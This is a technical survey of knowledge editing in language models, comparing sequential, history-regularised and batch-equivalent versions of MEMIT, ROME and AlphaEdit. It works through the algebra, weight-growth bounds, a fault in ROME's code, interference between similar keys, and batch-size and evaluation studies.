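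For the two facts, the rule gives the same weights as the joint update. After the first fact, the weights are (0.5, 0) and A₁ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so A₁⁻¹ has diagonal entries 0.5 and 1. Then k₂ᵀA₁⁻¹ = (0.3, 0.8) and the denominator is 1 + 0.82 = 1.82, so k₂ᵀA₂⁻¹ = (0.165, 0.440). The bracket is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the second update is (0.115, 0.308) and the weights become (0.615, 0.308).

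For a mini-batch of b facts, matrices replace the vectors:

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + \left(R - \Delta_j K\right)\left(I + K^\top A_j^{-1}K\right)^{-1}K^\top A_j^{-1}$$

Here K and R hold the new keys and their residuals against W₀, and the only new matrix to invert is b × b. In exact arithmetic, with fixed keys and values, the batch size doesn't affect the result, so editing 4,096 facts gives the same weights in 4,096 updates, 64 or one. Any difference between batch sizes with this editor would then be only rounding error.

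A sequential editor that matches the joint update also does any damage that the joint update does. After 10,000 single edits, it has in effect written one batch of 10,000. At a fixed λ, the new facts gain weight relative to the preserved knowledge as edits accumulate, just as they do in a large batch. Wang and colleagues' claim that equivalence to a well-defined joint objective guarantees stable editing is therefore too strong.

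### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the norm of the weights after t single edits. They assume that no key is longer than C_k, that no residual is longer than C_r, and that the keys cover every direction with average strength at least α. If λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the preserved-key matrix, the norm can exceed that of W₀ by at most:

| Rule | Bound on the increase | Growth with t |
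|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | C_r t / (2√λ_min) | linear |
| History-regularised | (C_r C_k / α)(1 + log t) | logarithmic |
| Batch-equivalent | C_r C_k / α | constant |

A history-agnostic step can always add the same amount. In the history-regularised rule, the matrix being inverted grows with every edit, so step s adds an amount at most proportional to 1/s, and the sum of these bounds grows logarithmically. In the joint solution, A and B both grow in proportion to t, and their ratio stays bounded. Trimming each update afterwards does not change the underlying rule's growth rate.

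To show that the bounds are tight, Liu and colleagues reduce the weights to a single number, with every key equal to 1 and a preservation weight of 1. If the residual in the formulas is 1 at every step, the history-agnostic rule adds ½ per edit, so 100 edits change the weight by 50. Over the same 100 edits, the history-regularised rule adds ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/101, or about 4.2, and the batch-equivalent rule adds 100/101, or about 0.99.

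The assumption of a fixed residual produces most of that gap. For the batch-equivalent rule, the residual refers to the original weights, so all 100 requests ask for the same output, 1. For the other two rules, if the editor measures residuals against the current weights, a residual that stays at 1 means that each request asks for an output one unit above whatever the weight now gives. With the target held at 1 instead, the residual shrinks as the weight approaches it:

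| Rule | Change after 100 edits, residual held at 1 | Change after 100 edits, target held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | 50 | 1.00 |
| History-regularised | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| Batch-equivalent | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The linear and logarithmic rates are therefore worst cases. Real edits have different keys and targets, so they won't settle as neatly as in the last column, but their residuals need not stay large.

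The assumption about α is also strong. Edited keys can't cover every direction until there are at least as many of them as a key has components (14,336 in Llama-3-8B), and the experiments stop at 10,000 edits. With fewer edited keys than that, the preserved keys keep the matrix invertible, but their contribution doesn't grow with t. The same proof steps then give only a linear bound for both the history-regularised and the batch-equivalent rule. The hierarchy of bounds therefore describes very long series and doesn't by itself explain a difference within 10,000 edits.

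The measured weights support this caution. With the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, the norm of the lowest edited layer rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000, and it was still growing, though more slowly. Liu and colleagues report that the three classes rank in practice in the order the bounds predict, but that the bounds become less useful near collapse, when keys and residuals grow along with the weights.

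### Whether AlphaEdit already matches a joint update

The history-regularised and batch-equivalent rules differ only in the residual, r. They are identical if the history-regularised editor computes r using the current weights and a target fixed in advance.

Liu and colleagues derive the history-regularised rule by deleting the correction Δk from the batch-equivalent rule, so the residual is measured against W₀. In the two-fact example, the second update uses a residual of 1, although only 0.7 remains to be written. The weights end at (0.665, 0.440), with outputs of 0.67 and 0.75.

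Wang and colleagues define AlphaEdit's residual as the target minus the output of the *current* weights. With that definition they prove by induction that a series of AlphaEdit updates adds up to one joint AlphaEdit update, for any sequence of batches. The same holds for MEMIT once it keeps the keys of earlier edits, which is the version they call "sequential MEMIT". (Their appendix restates the general result with residuals against W₀. The example above shows that this version is false, and it is presumably a slip, since the main text and the proof for AlphaEdit use the current weights.)

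A test of this result on four models compared one joint update of 2,000 CounterFact facts with a series of updates that wrote 100 facts each. MEMIT and AlphaEdit each scored nearly the same either way.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Liu and colleagues that history-regularised editors, including AlphaEdit, fall behind joint editing over thousands of single edits. The results probably differ because the targets are computed differently. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the editor recomputes the target values after each edit, using the model as edited so far, which they mention as a source of slight numerical differences. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues takes every key and residual from the original model.

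An editor that searches for each target on the current model matches a joint update on those same targets, but a joint editor would have found different ones. The search starts from the current output and looks for a change that produces the new answer. If earlier edits have displaced that output, the new target may include the displacement, and the editor then writes it into the weights as if it were intended. The one-number example with the residual held at 1 is the extreme case. Such errors have little time to build up over 20 steps, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but much more over 10,000.

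Neither paper isolates this cause. The comparison by Liu and colleagues would isolate it if their history-regularised editors measured residuals against the current weights, because then only the targets would differ. But their formulas use the same symbol for these residuals as for residuals against W₀, so the missing correction could account for some of the gap.

### Extending the idea to other editors

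SimIE (Simulating Ideal Editor) was an earlier attempt to recover joint performance in a series of edits. Guo, Guo and colleagues designed it to work with existing editors (*Towards Lifelong Model Editing via Simulating Ideal Editor*, 2025). They define the ideal change as the smallest one that solves a linear system for the edits, and they approximate it recursively under two assumptions. They prove that if one assumption fails, the result is still either near-optimal or stable. If both fail, there is a trade-off between the two properties.

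As Liu and colleagues describe it, SimIE takes the change Δ̄ proposed by the base editor and replaces the residual r with Δ̄k, the effect of that change on the new key. It then applies the same recursion, except that an identity matrix replaces the preserved keys in A.

The first substitution causes no error with ROME, because ROME's update reproduces the residual exactly. MEMIT's update reproduces only part of it, so SimIE would shrink the edit twice. If MEMIT computes each change from the original weights, the two-fact example ends at half the joint solution. The second substitution is harmless in the example because C₀ is the identity there. In a real model, the second substitution removes information about which directions ordinary text uses.

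Guo and colleagues report that SimIE brings standard editors up to the level of specialised lifelong ones. Liu and colleagues say those tests went up to 1,000 sequential edits. They ran longer tests of SimIE with MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in which CounterFact success fell from 98.8% after 300 single edits to zero after 6,000. ZsRE success fell less, from 96.5% to 74.8%. These measurements come from a competitor and cover only one base editor, so they are weak evidence of how SimIE performs with others.

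Wang and colleagues extend the principle to PRUNE and RECT. PRUNE removes components of an update that are larger than those of the original weight matrix, while RECT keeps only a set proportion of the update's entries, chosen by relative weight change. Both kinds of trimming move the weights away from the joint solution. To compensate, they record the difference between the trimmed and untrimmed update, multiply it by the current A and subtract the result when they compute the next update. Before it is trimmed, the next update brings the weights exactly back to the joint solution.

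Their ablation on CounterFact separates the two ingredients. Each cell gives the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores:

| Version | PRUNE | RECT |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier edits included, trimming corrected | 99.9 / 94.9 / 79.9 | 99.9 / 94.3 / 81.6 |
| Earlier edits included, trimming uncorrected | 99.8 / 95.2 / 80.2 | 97.0 / 83.6 / 84.9 |
| Ordinary update repeated | 56.3 / 53.9 / 48.2 | 60.4 / 58.4 / 46.8 |

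The scores in the last row are close to chance. Nearly all the difference comes from accounting for earlier edits, and the correction matters only for RECT, since PRUNE's threshold rarely removes anything. Wang and colleagues conclude that reliable sequential editing doesn't need these regularisers. The results support this for efficacy, but uncorrected RECT had the best neighbourhood score in the table, so trimming still preserved nearby facts better, with some loss of generality.

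### Where the equivalence fails

The proof requires fixed keys and values, so the editor must keep the original weights and run the original model for every new fact. This is simple when the editor changes only one layer, or when each edited layer has an independent objective. Liu and colleagues used independent objectives in their main experiments.

In standard MEMIT, an edit to a lower layer changes the inputs of the layers above. In a series, the sums A and B for an upper layer include keys and residuals computed in earlier steps, when the lower layers had different weights. A joint update would compute all of them after the final change to the lower layers, so the series and the joint update end at different weights.

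Liu and colleagues measured the effect with 10,000 single edits on Qwen3-8B. They kept MEMIT's layer-by-layer procedure and computed the targets in two ways, on the original model or on the current one:

| Schedule and targets | CounterFact: success / rewordings | ZsRE: success / rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Joint update | 92.1 / 50.1 | 91.3 / 85.9 |
| Series, targets from the original model | 89.7 / 48.2 | 88.8 / 83.7 |
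| Series, targets from the current model | 93.8 / 48.1 | 98.3 / 89.9 |

With targets from the original model, the series scores two or three points below the joint update. With targets from the current model, it scores higher than the joint update, by seven points of success on ZsRE. Liu and colleagues suggest that these targets adapt to the changes in the lower layers. They report no error bars, so the smaller gaps may be noise. But the ZsRE result is a warning that the joint update, though optimal for its own least-squares objective, can score lower on the edits themselves than another procedure. The result also complicates the earlier explanation of AlphaEdit's decline, since targets from the current model helped here.

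Rounding is a separate problem. A recursive method carries its numerical errors forward, and 10,000 steps give them time to grow. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of computing the same rule in float32, the standard 32-bit number format, again on Qwen3-8B. These are the success rates:

| Computation | CounterFact, 2,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
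| Joint update | 97.6 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Recursive inverse and recursive weights | 95.3 | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| New inverse each step, recursive weights | 96.9 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| New inverse each step, weights computed from W₀ | 97.6 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

The fully recursive version loses ten points on CounterFact. The version in the last row loses none, because it keeps only the sums A and B and solves the whole joint problem again at every step, but this removes the saving that made the recursion attractive. Liu and colleagues' main results for Qwen3-8B match the last row, while their running times come from the fully recursive version, so the reported accuracy and speed come from different computations.

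### When the same fact changes twice

A user who edits a model over time will sometimes correct the same fact more than once, for instance when an office changes hands again. Least squares has no notion of a later request replacing an earlier one. If the key k appears with the values v₁ and v₂, the two error terms combine into

$$\|Wk - v_1\|^2 + \|Wk - v_2\|^2 = 2\left\|Wk - \frac{v_1+v_2}{2}\right\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

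so the joint update aims at the average. That vector need not stand for either answer. With m different answers, the newest counts for only 1/m of the target. EMMET's exact constraints would contradict each other and have no solution at all.

Protecting earlier edits is a disadvantage when the user wants to replace one of them. Suppose the first fact in the small example is set to 1 and later changed to −1. A joint MEMIT update gives 0, and so does the batch-equivalent series, which moves from 0.5 to 0 at the second request. History-agnostic MEMIT ends at −0.25, and sequential ROME ends at −1, the value the user wants.

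The editor therefore has to delete the old request as well as add the new one. Wang and colleagues give a formula that subtracts the overlapping key and value from the running sums. As printed, the formula uses the resolved value in the subtracted pair. When the latest answer should replace the earlier one, the resolved value is the new value, so the two terms cancel and the update is zero. The formula works if the subtracted pair uses the *old* value instead. In the example, this changes the output from 0.5 to −0.5, which is what a fresh model would get from the new fact alone.

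To delete individual edits, you need a record of each edit's key and value, because the running sums don't store them separately. For one layer of Llama-3-8B, a key and a value together take about 74 kB in float32, or 0.74 GB for 10,000 facts.

Two compatible facts about one subject cause the same difficulty, because they share a key. If an editor changes both Percy Snow's position and his birthplace, and computes both targets on the original model, least squares averages two vectors that each carry only one of the changes. Deleting the older request would be wrong, because the user wants both changes. A target computed on the model after the first edit can build on that edit. The equivalence theorem does not account for this advantage of recomputing values.

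## The two extremes: one large batch, or one fact at a time

Updating thousands of facts at once requires one set of weights that works for all of them. Editing one fact at a time avoids that problem, but each new edit can damage earlier ones. Researchers have tested both approaches with up to 10,000 facts. Accuracy falls slowly as a joint update grows, while a plain series of single edits usually ruins the model within a few hundred steps. The model lasts longer only if the editing method takes earlier edits into account.

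### How far one joint update goes

In 2022, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J at once. Efficacy was 98.9, the paraphrase score 88.6 and the composite 85.8. The neighbourhood score, which measures whether facts about similar subjects stay intact, fell from 83.5 before editing to 73.7. On the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the composite was 82.0. On ZsRE, under a stricter rule that the correct answer must be the model's top prediction, GPT-J's efficacy was 96.7.

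Two years later, *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* compared MEMIT with EMMET at batch sizes of 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 10,000. Gupta and colleagues treated each batch as an independent edit, so the comparison isolates the effect of a single update's size. The two methods scored almost identically, and the largest batch that one-layer MEMIT could handle varied with the model.

The number of components in a key, which caps the size of an exact update, doesn't explain this variation. Llama-2-7B has larger keys than GPT-2 XL (11,008 components versus 6,400) but had a lower limit (256 facts versus 1,024). Gupta and colleagues took λ and the other settings from earlier work, so better tuning for large batches might have raised the limits. The results for the smallest batches are less certain, since the batches of four covered only 100 facts in total.

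More recent figures come from Liu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. On Qwen3-8B, their batch-equivalent version of MEMIT had the same scores as the joint update with 2,000 and 10,000 facts, so its results at other sizes are a good guide to what a joint update would achieve there:

| Facts | CounterFact: success / rewordings / neighbours | ZsRE: success / rewordings / unrelated facts |
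|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 / 54.4 / 11.3 | 94.8 / 89.1 / 38.2 |
| 2,000 | 97.6 / 53.1 / 10.8 | 94.5 / 88.0 / 38.1 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 / 51.6 / 9.9 | 93.4 / 86.7 / 37.8 |
| 8,000 | 93.1 / 50.1 / 9.2 | 91.3 / 84.8 / 37.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 / 49.0 / 8.8 | 90.9 / 84.5 / 37.2 |

These scores are lower than those from 2022 partly because Liu and colleagues apply the top-answer rule to CounterFact too. CounterFact success falls gradually, by a little under one point per thousand facts and slightly faster towards the end. Updating 10,000 facts at once still results in far more successful edits than updating 5,000, about 9,130 compared with 4,785.

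Accuracy doesn't always fall with size over this range. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, wrote 2,000 and then 5,000 facts with joint MEMIT on two other models:

| Model and dataset | Efficacy, 2,000 facts | Efficacy, 5,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 94.6 | 96.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 99.5 | 99.4 |
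| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 95.5 | 94.5 |

Only the last row shows a decline of one point or more. This weighs against Yu and colleagues' argument that interference between edits substantially reduces precision as the number of edits grows. An easier scoring rule could hide some of the loss on CounterFact. Their neighbourhood score there is 88% for Llama-3-8B, which would be very hard to reach if the true answer had to be the model's top choice. But ZsRE normally uses that stricter rule, and Llama-3-8B's efficacy did not fall there either.

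### Several facts about one subject

Batched edits lose accuracy partly because a batch may contain several facts about the same subject, which share a key but need different values.

The MEMIT formula predicts how much of each edit survives. Suppose a batch contains m facts with the same key k and residuals r₁ to r_m, and no other facts with similar keys. With s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k as before, the update changes the output for k by

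$$\Delta k = \frac{s}{\lambda + ms}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

For a typical key at MEMIT's default λ, s and λ are about equal, so each fact gets about 1/(m + 1) of its residual. That is a half for one fact, a third for two and a sixth for five. Each fact also receives the same share of the changes meant for the others. Lowering λ raises the share, but never above 1/m.

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) examined this conflict in *MEMIT-Merge*. In batches with many facts about one subject, MEMIT's success rate fell to around 50% as the batch grew. They instead search for one value vector that serves all the facts about a subject. This can work because the layers above the edit also process the rest of the prompt, so the same vector for Percy Snow can lead to "goaltender" after a question about his position and to a new city after a question about his birthplace. With this change, the success rate stayed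 above 90%.

How much this matters on the standard benchmarks depends on how often subjects repeat. The ROME paper reports 20,391 subjects among CounterFact's 21,919 records. If the repeated subjects come in pairs, a random sample of 2,000 records contains about 25 facts (1.3%) that share a subject with another fact in the sample, and a sample of 10,000 contains about 640 (6.4%). The share rises by about five percentage points between these two sizes, while success on Qwen3-8B fell by 6.3 points. Many of the paired facts would still pass the test because each keeps part of its change, so shared subjects may explain some of the decline, but probably not most of it.

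### Different subjects with similar keys

Two keys don't have to be identical to conflict. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, prove a general inequality for this. With two facts, it takes one line. If the new matrix W + Δ maps k₁ to v₁ and k₂ to v₂, it must also map k₁ − k₂ to v₁ − v₂, and so

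$$\|W + \Delta\|_{\text{op}} \ge \frac{\|v_1 - v_2\|}{\|k_1 - k_2\|}$$

The norm on the left is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If two subjects have nearly the same key but need very different values, the matrix has to stretch the tiny difference between the keys into a large difference between the values.

The conflicting pair in the earlier two-fact example meets this bound exactly. The keys have an overlap of 0.99, so they are 0.141 apart, while the wanted values, 1 and −1, are 2 apart. The matrix must therefore stretch by a factor of at least 2/0.141, or about 14.1. The square of that factor is EMMET's preservation cost of 200.

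Larger batches are more likely to contain such pairs. A batch of 2,000 facts contains about 2 million pairs of facts and a batch of 10,000 contains about 50 million, so a typical fact's closest neighbour is closer in the larger batch. The harm also depends on the values. When similar keys need similar changes, each edit helps the other, as in the worked example.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of similarity at a fixed batch size. They used Gemini 3 to write facts that all follow the pattern "The capital of [Country] is [City]", in French and Chinese, and compared them with varied ZsRE facts translated into the same languages. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT had these success rates:

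| 100 facts in the batch | Success |
|---|---|
| Varied facts | 86% |
| Capitals, in French | 71% |
| Capitals, in Chinese | 64% |
| Capitals, half in each language | 56% |

AlphaEdit showed a similar pattern. MEMIT did worse on 100 facts about capitals than it had on 5,000 varied ZsRE facts in earlier tests on the same model, which suggests that the content of a batch can matter more than its size.

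The cause is less certain. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to shared meaning and sentence structure. They measured how much the edit vectors point in directions common to similar sentences, but did not measure the overlap between keys. Facts about capitals may also be harder to overwrite than the more obscure facts in ZsRE because they appear so often in the training data.

The proposed remedy freezes the model's weights, trains small modules that change its internal vectors, and removes the shared directions from each edit. It reached 92% on the capitals, but it differs from MEMIT in many other ways. In a test with 1,000 ZsRE facts, dropping the loss term that removes the shared directions lowered efficacy only from 95.5 to 93.3. Removing those directions therefore seems to account for a small part of the method's advantage.

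Huang and colleagues ran five editors on GPT-J and compared the key of each edited fact with the keys of related facts. Some related facts should change with the edit, such as details that depend on a player's team, and others should stay the same, such as his nationality. On average, 62.5% of the first group changed correctly, and 64.7% of the second group changed when they should not have. The facts that should have stayed the same were more likely to change when their keys were closer to the edited key. For the facts that should have changed, moderate similarity worked best, and very high similarity could hurt if the targets differed. Both patterns fit the algebra, but Huang and colleagues treat them as correlations because they did not vary the similarity themselves.

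An ablation of their editor comes closer to a causal test. The editor searches for the targets of related facts together and adds a penalty when close keys have distant targets. Removing this penalty on Llama-3-8B lowered three measures of whether related facts follow the edit by about 11 points each, but lowered success on the edits themselves only from 96.2 to 95.0. This supports the view that the combination of keys and targets matters. However, the test used small groups of logically related facts, and the effect could be smaller in a batch of thousands of unrelated facts.

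MEMIT finds each fact's target without information about the other facts in the batch. Liu and colleagues call this an open problem because the targets may be hard to reconcile in one update. They see promise in EAMET (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which optimises the targets across the whole set of edits.

### Gradual and sudden forgetting in a series

Early results were much worse for single edits made in sequence. In the MEMIT paper, ROME scored near chance after 10,000 edits, but this result didn't show how performance declined over the series. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tracked that decline. Gupta and colleagues edited models with ROME and MEMIT and repeatedly tested them on earlier edits and unrelated language tasks.

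They found that the model at first gradually lost earlier edits and became worse at the unrelated tasks, then collapsed abruptly. With ROME, a single edit could make the model useless. The researchers called these *disabling edits*.

The algebra predicts the gradual phase. In the two-fact example, ROME's second edit moved the output for the first fact from 1 to 1.24, and each of thousands of later edits can add a similar error. The reason that editing one particular fact can break a model is less obvious. In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli traced the failure to a fault in ROME's published code.

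ROME's formula uses the same averaged key everywhere. The code used this average, k̄, in one place and the key from the bare prompt, k_b, in others. It therefore computed

$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk_b)\,\bar{k}^\top C_0^{-1}}{\bar{k}^\top C_0^{-1}k_b}$$

In the correct formula, the denominator is a kind of squared length and is always positive. Here it is an overlap between two different vectors, which can be close to zero, making the update very large.

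Suppose C₀ is the identity, the averaged key is (1, 0), the bare key is (0.1, 0.995) and the residual is 1. The overlap is 0.1, so the code produces Δ = (10, 0), while the correct formula with the averaged key gives (1, 0). The faulty update looks correct on the bare prompt, where it changes the output by exactly 1, but it changes the output by about 10 in other contexts, where the subject's key is close to the average. With an overlap of 0.01, that change would be about 100. The two keys can differ greatly when the subject comes first in the prompt, as in "Percy Snow, the", because the bare version then has no text before the subject.

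The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. With it, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli no longer saw disabling edits in long series, and *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* uses r-ROME for its comparisons. Older results for sequential ROME, including those in the MEMIT paper, may therefore reflect both the effects of sequential editing and the fault in the original version.

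The fault is not the whole explanation for collapse, however. Later tests found it in editors whose formulas use one key consistently.

### Ten thousand single edits under three rules

In the largest of these tests, Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 edits, one fact per update, to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They edited layers 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL, 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 4 to 8 in the other two. They built history-agnostic, history-regularised and batch-equivalent versions of MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit, so that the three versions can be compared without changing the underlying editor.

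The three kinds of editor ranked in the same order on CounterFact and ZsRE. History-agnostic editors, including EMMET, which is almost identical to ROME when editing one fact, typically deteriorated after a few hundred edits. History-regularised editors lasted for thousands of edits but could still fail. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit had failed on both the edits and sentiment classification after about 2,000 CounterFact edits, and history-regularised MEMIT declined sharply at around 6,000. The batch-equivalent editors kept working through the last edit.

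The scores after 300 and 6,000 edits show the size of the difference. PMET is a refinement of MEMIT without protection for earlier edits, and these are its success rates next to those of batch-equivalent MEMIT:

| Model and editor | CounterFact, 300 | CounterFact, 6,000 | ZsRE, 300 | ZsRE, 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PMET | 79.7 | 0 | 96.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, batch-equivalent | 99.3 | 96.4 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
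| GPT-J, PMET | 79.1 | 0 | 96.0 | 0 |
| GPT-J, batch-equivalent | 98.9 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 78.5 | 0 | 95.2 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL, batch-equivalent | 98.2 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 96.2 |

A success rate of zero means that the model no longer gives the right answer even for the most recent edits, which should still have worked if PMET had only forgotten its older ones. On ZsRE, PMET was nearly as good as the batch-equivalent editor after 300 edits, so a short test would have missed the problem.

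After all 10,000 CounterFact edits, the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit had a success rate of 92.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 95.6% on GPT-J and 90.2% on GPT-2 XL. The success rates on reworded prompts were lower, at 71.4%, 61.5% and 59.4% respectively.

The neighbourhood scores of 20.8, 11.9 and 9.2 are low mostly because the scoring rule is strict. Liu and colleagues also tested SERAC, an editor that stores facts in an external memory and leaves the weights unchanged. It failed to apply any of the edits, so its neighbourhood scores of 21.6, 12.5 and 10.2 are roughly those of the original models. Ten thousand edits therefore lowered the scores by about one point or less.

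General ability also held up. These are the results for batch-equivalent MEMIT on Qwen3-8B with CounterFact:

| Edits | Sentiment (SST-2) | MMLU | Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | Inference (NLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83.0 | 72.5 | 71.5 | 83.5 |
| 5,000 | 84.0 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| 10,000 | 81.5 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 80.5 |

Every score is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests that each test had about 200 questions. With so few questions, the standard error is around three points, so none of these declines is clearly more than noise. The tests can rule out a collapse, but they can't detect a loss of one or two points.

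### Weight growth and loss of ability

Liu and colleagues attribute the ranking to the growth of the weights, and the measured norms follow the same order as their bounds. With history-regularised MEMIT, the norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as sentiment classification and editing performance dropped.

The association across rules is strong, but Liu and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. Their main plots sample both quantities only once every 400 edits, and a history-agnostic editor can collapse between two neighbouring points, so the plots can't show whether the norm changed before or after the model lost ability. The full curves for the norm are also less orderly. With history-agnostic editors, the norm swings up and down, most strongly on GPT-J, and can fall a long way in a single step.

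Within one rule, the link is much looser. These are the norms of the edited layers in Qwen3-8B with batch-equivalent MEMIT on CounterFact:

| Edits | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 170 | 177 | 181 | 182 | 191 |
| 5,000 | 193 | 183 | 185 | 187 | 202 |
| 10,000 | 212 | 189 | 189 | 192 | 214 |

On CounterFact, the norm of layer 4 grew by 25% while general ability barely changed. On ZsRE, it grew by almost as much, from 168 to 208. Edit success fell by 7.5 points on CounterFact but only 3.9 on ZsRE, so similar increases in the norm can accompany quite different drops in edit success.

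One reason is that the norm is a crude measure of change. It can stay constant while the matrix changes a great deal, and it understates changes at right angles to the existing weights. If the change to layer 4 between 1,000 and 10,000 edits was at right angles to the weights, its size was √(212² − 170²), or about 127, which is three-quarters of the matrix's norm at 1,000 edits.

The norm also doesn't account for direction. A change of a given size does more harm if ordinary text often produces keys in that direction. A better measure is the shift in the outputs for the preserved keys, ‖(W_t − W₀)K₀‖. Liu and colleagues measured this too and found that it ranks the rules in the same order as the norm, with the smallest shift for batch-equivalent MEMIT. The shift is a more plausible cause of lost ability than the norm, but since the rankings match, they can't show which is responsible.

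Weight growth and model breakdown may also reinforce each other. As the weights grow, the keys and residuals of later edits can grow too, which leads to larger updates. Such a feedback loop would produce a sudden failure even if no single edit were faulty. Some of the growth in the norm would then be a symptom of a model that is already breaking down.

One of their experiments varied the weight of earlier edits' keys in MEMIT's update. Raising this weight from 0 to 0.5 moved the editor smoothly from history-agnostic to history-regularised behaviour, and the editor also lasted longer. This is good evidence that protecting earlier edits improves stability, but the protection affects the norm, the preserved outputs and the earlier edits all at once.

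In the other experiment, the researchers trimmed the updates of history-agnostic AlphaEdit with four methods, including RECT and PRUNE. Trimming reduced the growth of the weights and delayed the collapse, but only by a few hundred edits. This suggests that the size of the updates contributes to the damage, although trimming also changes their direction. A cleaner test would compare edited models whose weights have the same norm but different effects on the preserved keys. ENCORE constrains the norm directly, which comes closer to isolating its role.

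## The same number of facts in batches of different sizes

Yoon and colleagues claimed that larger batches are not always better. They wrote 4,096 facts into Llama-3-8B at several batch sizes and got their best results from four batches of 1,024. In later experiments on the same model, MEMIT did worse as its batches got smaller, which suggests that larger batches are better. But the experiments used different total numbers of facts, layers and scoring rules, and after accounting for these differences, the results disagree less than they first appear to.

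### Four batches of 1,024

Yoon and colleagues first tested single updates, using MEMIT and EMMET to edit layer 1 with batches of 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 CounterFact facts. Most scores fell as the batch grew, the neighbourhood score most and efficacy least, but MEMIT's paraphrase score rose sharply between 16 and 64 facts. They don't explain the rise. A batch of 16 facts has only about 32 rewordings, so it could be chance if they tested just one such batch.

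In the first experiment, larger batches also put more facts in the model, so the results can't show which schedule is best. The second experiment fixed the total at 4,096 facts and compared batch sizes of 1, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096, applying each batch to the model edited by the previous one.

The single batch of 4,096 had the worst efficacy, paraphrase and composite scores, below even those of 4,096 single edits. Larger batches had better neighbourhood scores. Yoon and colleagues judged 1,024 the best batch size for both MEMIT and EMMET.

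This result favours an intermediate batch size of 1,024, the second-largest tested. Yoon and colleagues conclude, however, that small, frequent batches outperform large ones, which doesn't fit this result. The largest sizes tested were a factor of four apart, so the true optimum could be anywhere between 256 and 4,096.

### Weak points in the Llama-3 study

Yoon and colleagues tuned the preservation weight λ at a batch size of 1,024 and used that value for every batch size. This gives 1,024 an advantage, because the other sizes might have done better with a different λ.

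Their choice of λ is printed as 5 × 10⁻⁴, probably a misprint for 5 × 10⁴, and the two values would give very different results. At 5 × 10⁴, a batch of 1,024 has a composite score of 86.5. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, MEMIT would be almost the same as EMMET, which has a composite score of 74.2 in its own tuning table.

The EMMET runs used λ = 0. The paper's EMMET formula contains no λ, so this is most likely the constant added to the diagonal of G to keep the calculation stable. When that constant is zero, EMMET's update is meant to be exact, and the weight on preservation then has no effect. So a badly chosen preservation weight can't explain why EMMET also did best at a batch size of 1,024.

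Repeated subjects in CounterFact may be another reason for EMMET's result. If they come in pairs, a random sample of 4,096 facts contains about 53 pairs that share a subject, compared with about three in a sample of 1,024. An exact update can't fit both facts in a pair if they need different values. Without the stabilising constant, the update depends on how the software handles an almost singular matrix, which would harm larger batches more.

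Yoon and colleagues also don't say which facts they scored during a series. If they tested only the latest batch, rather than all the facts written so far, the scores don't reflect forgetting of earlier batches, which makes small batches look better than they are.

They also didn't measure general ability. They report how varied the generated text is, which can reveal a broken model, for single edits and the tuning runs, but not for the comparison of batch sizes. That comparison covers one model and one dataset, and they didn't repeat the runs in a different order.

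### A thousand real corrections

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested batch size under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions with correct answers, from the question-answering datasets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each edit corrected a wrong answer that the model had given.

Yang and colleagues also changed the scoring by letting the model write freely until it stopped and having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the answer. Editing researchers commonly use *teacher forcing*, which feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts the next token. An early mistake therefore can't affect the rest of the answer. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it misses any errors the model would have added afterwards.

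They measured the effect of each change with 3,000 separate MEMIT edits on Llama-3-8B:

| Scoring, with each change added to the last | Success |
|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 96.5% |
| Instruction to answer the question added to the prompt | 90.7% |
| Model generates from its own words | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the answer | 70.4% |
| Model continues until it stops naturally | 52.9% |

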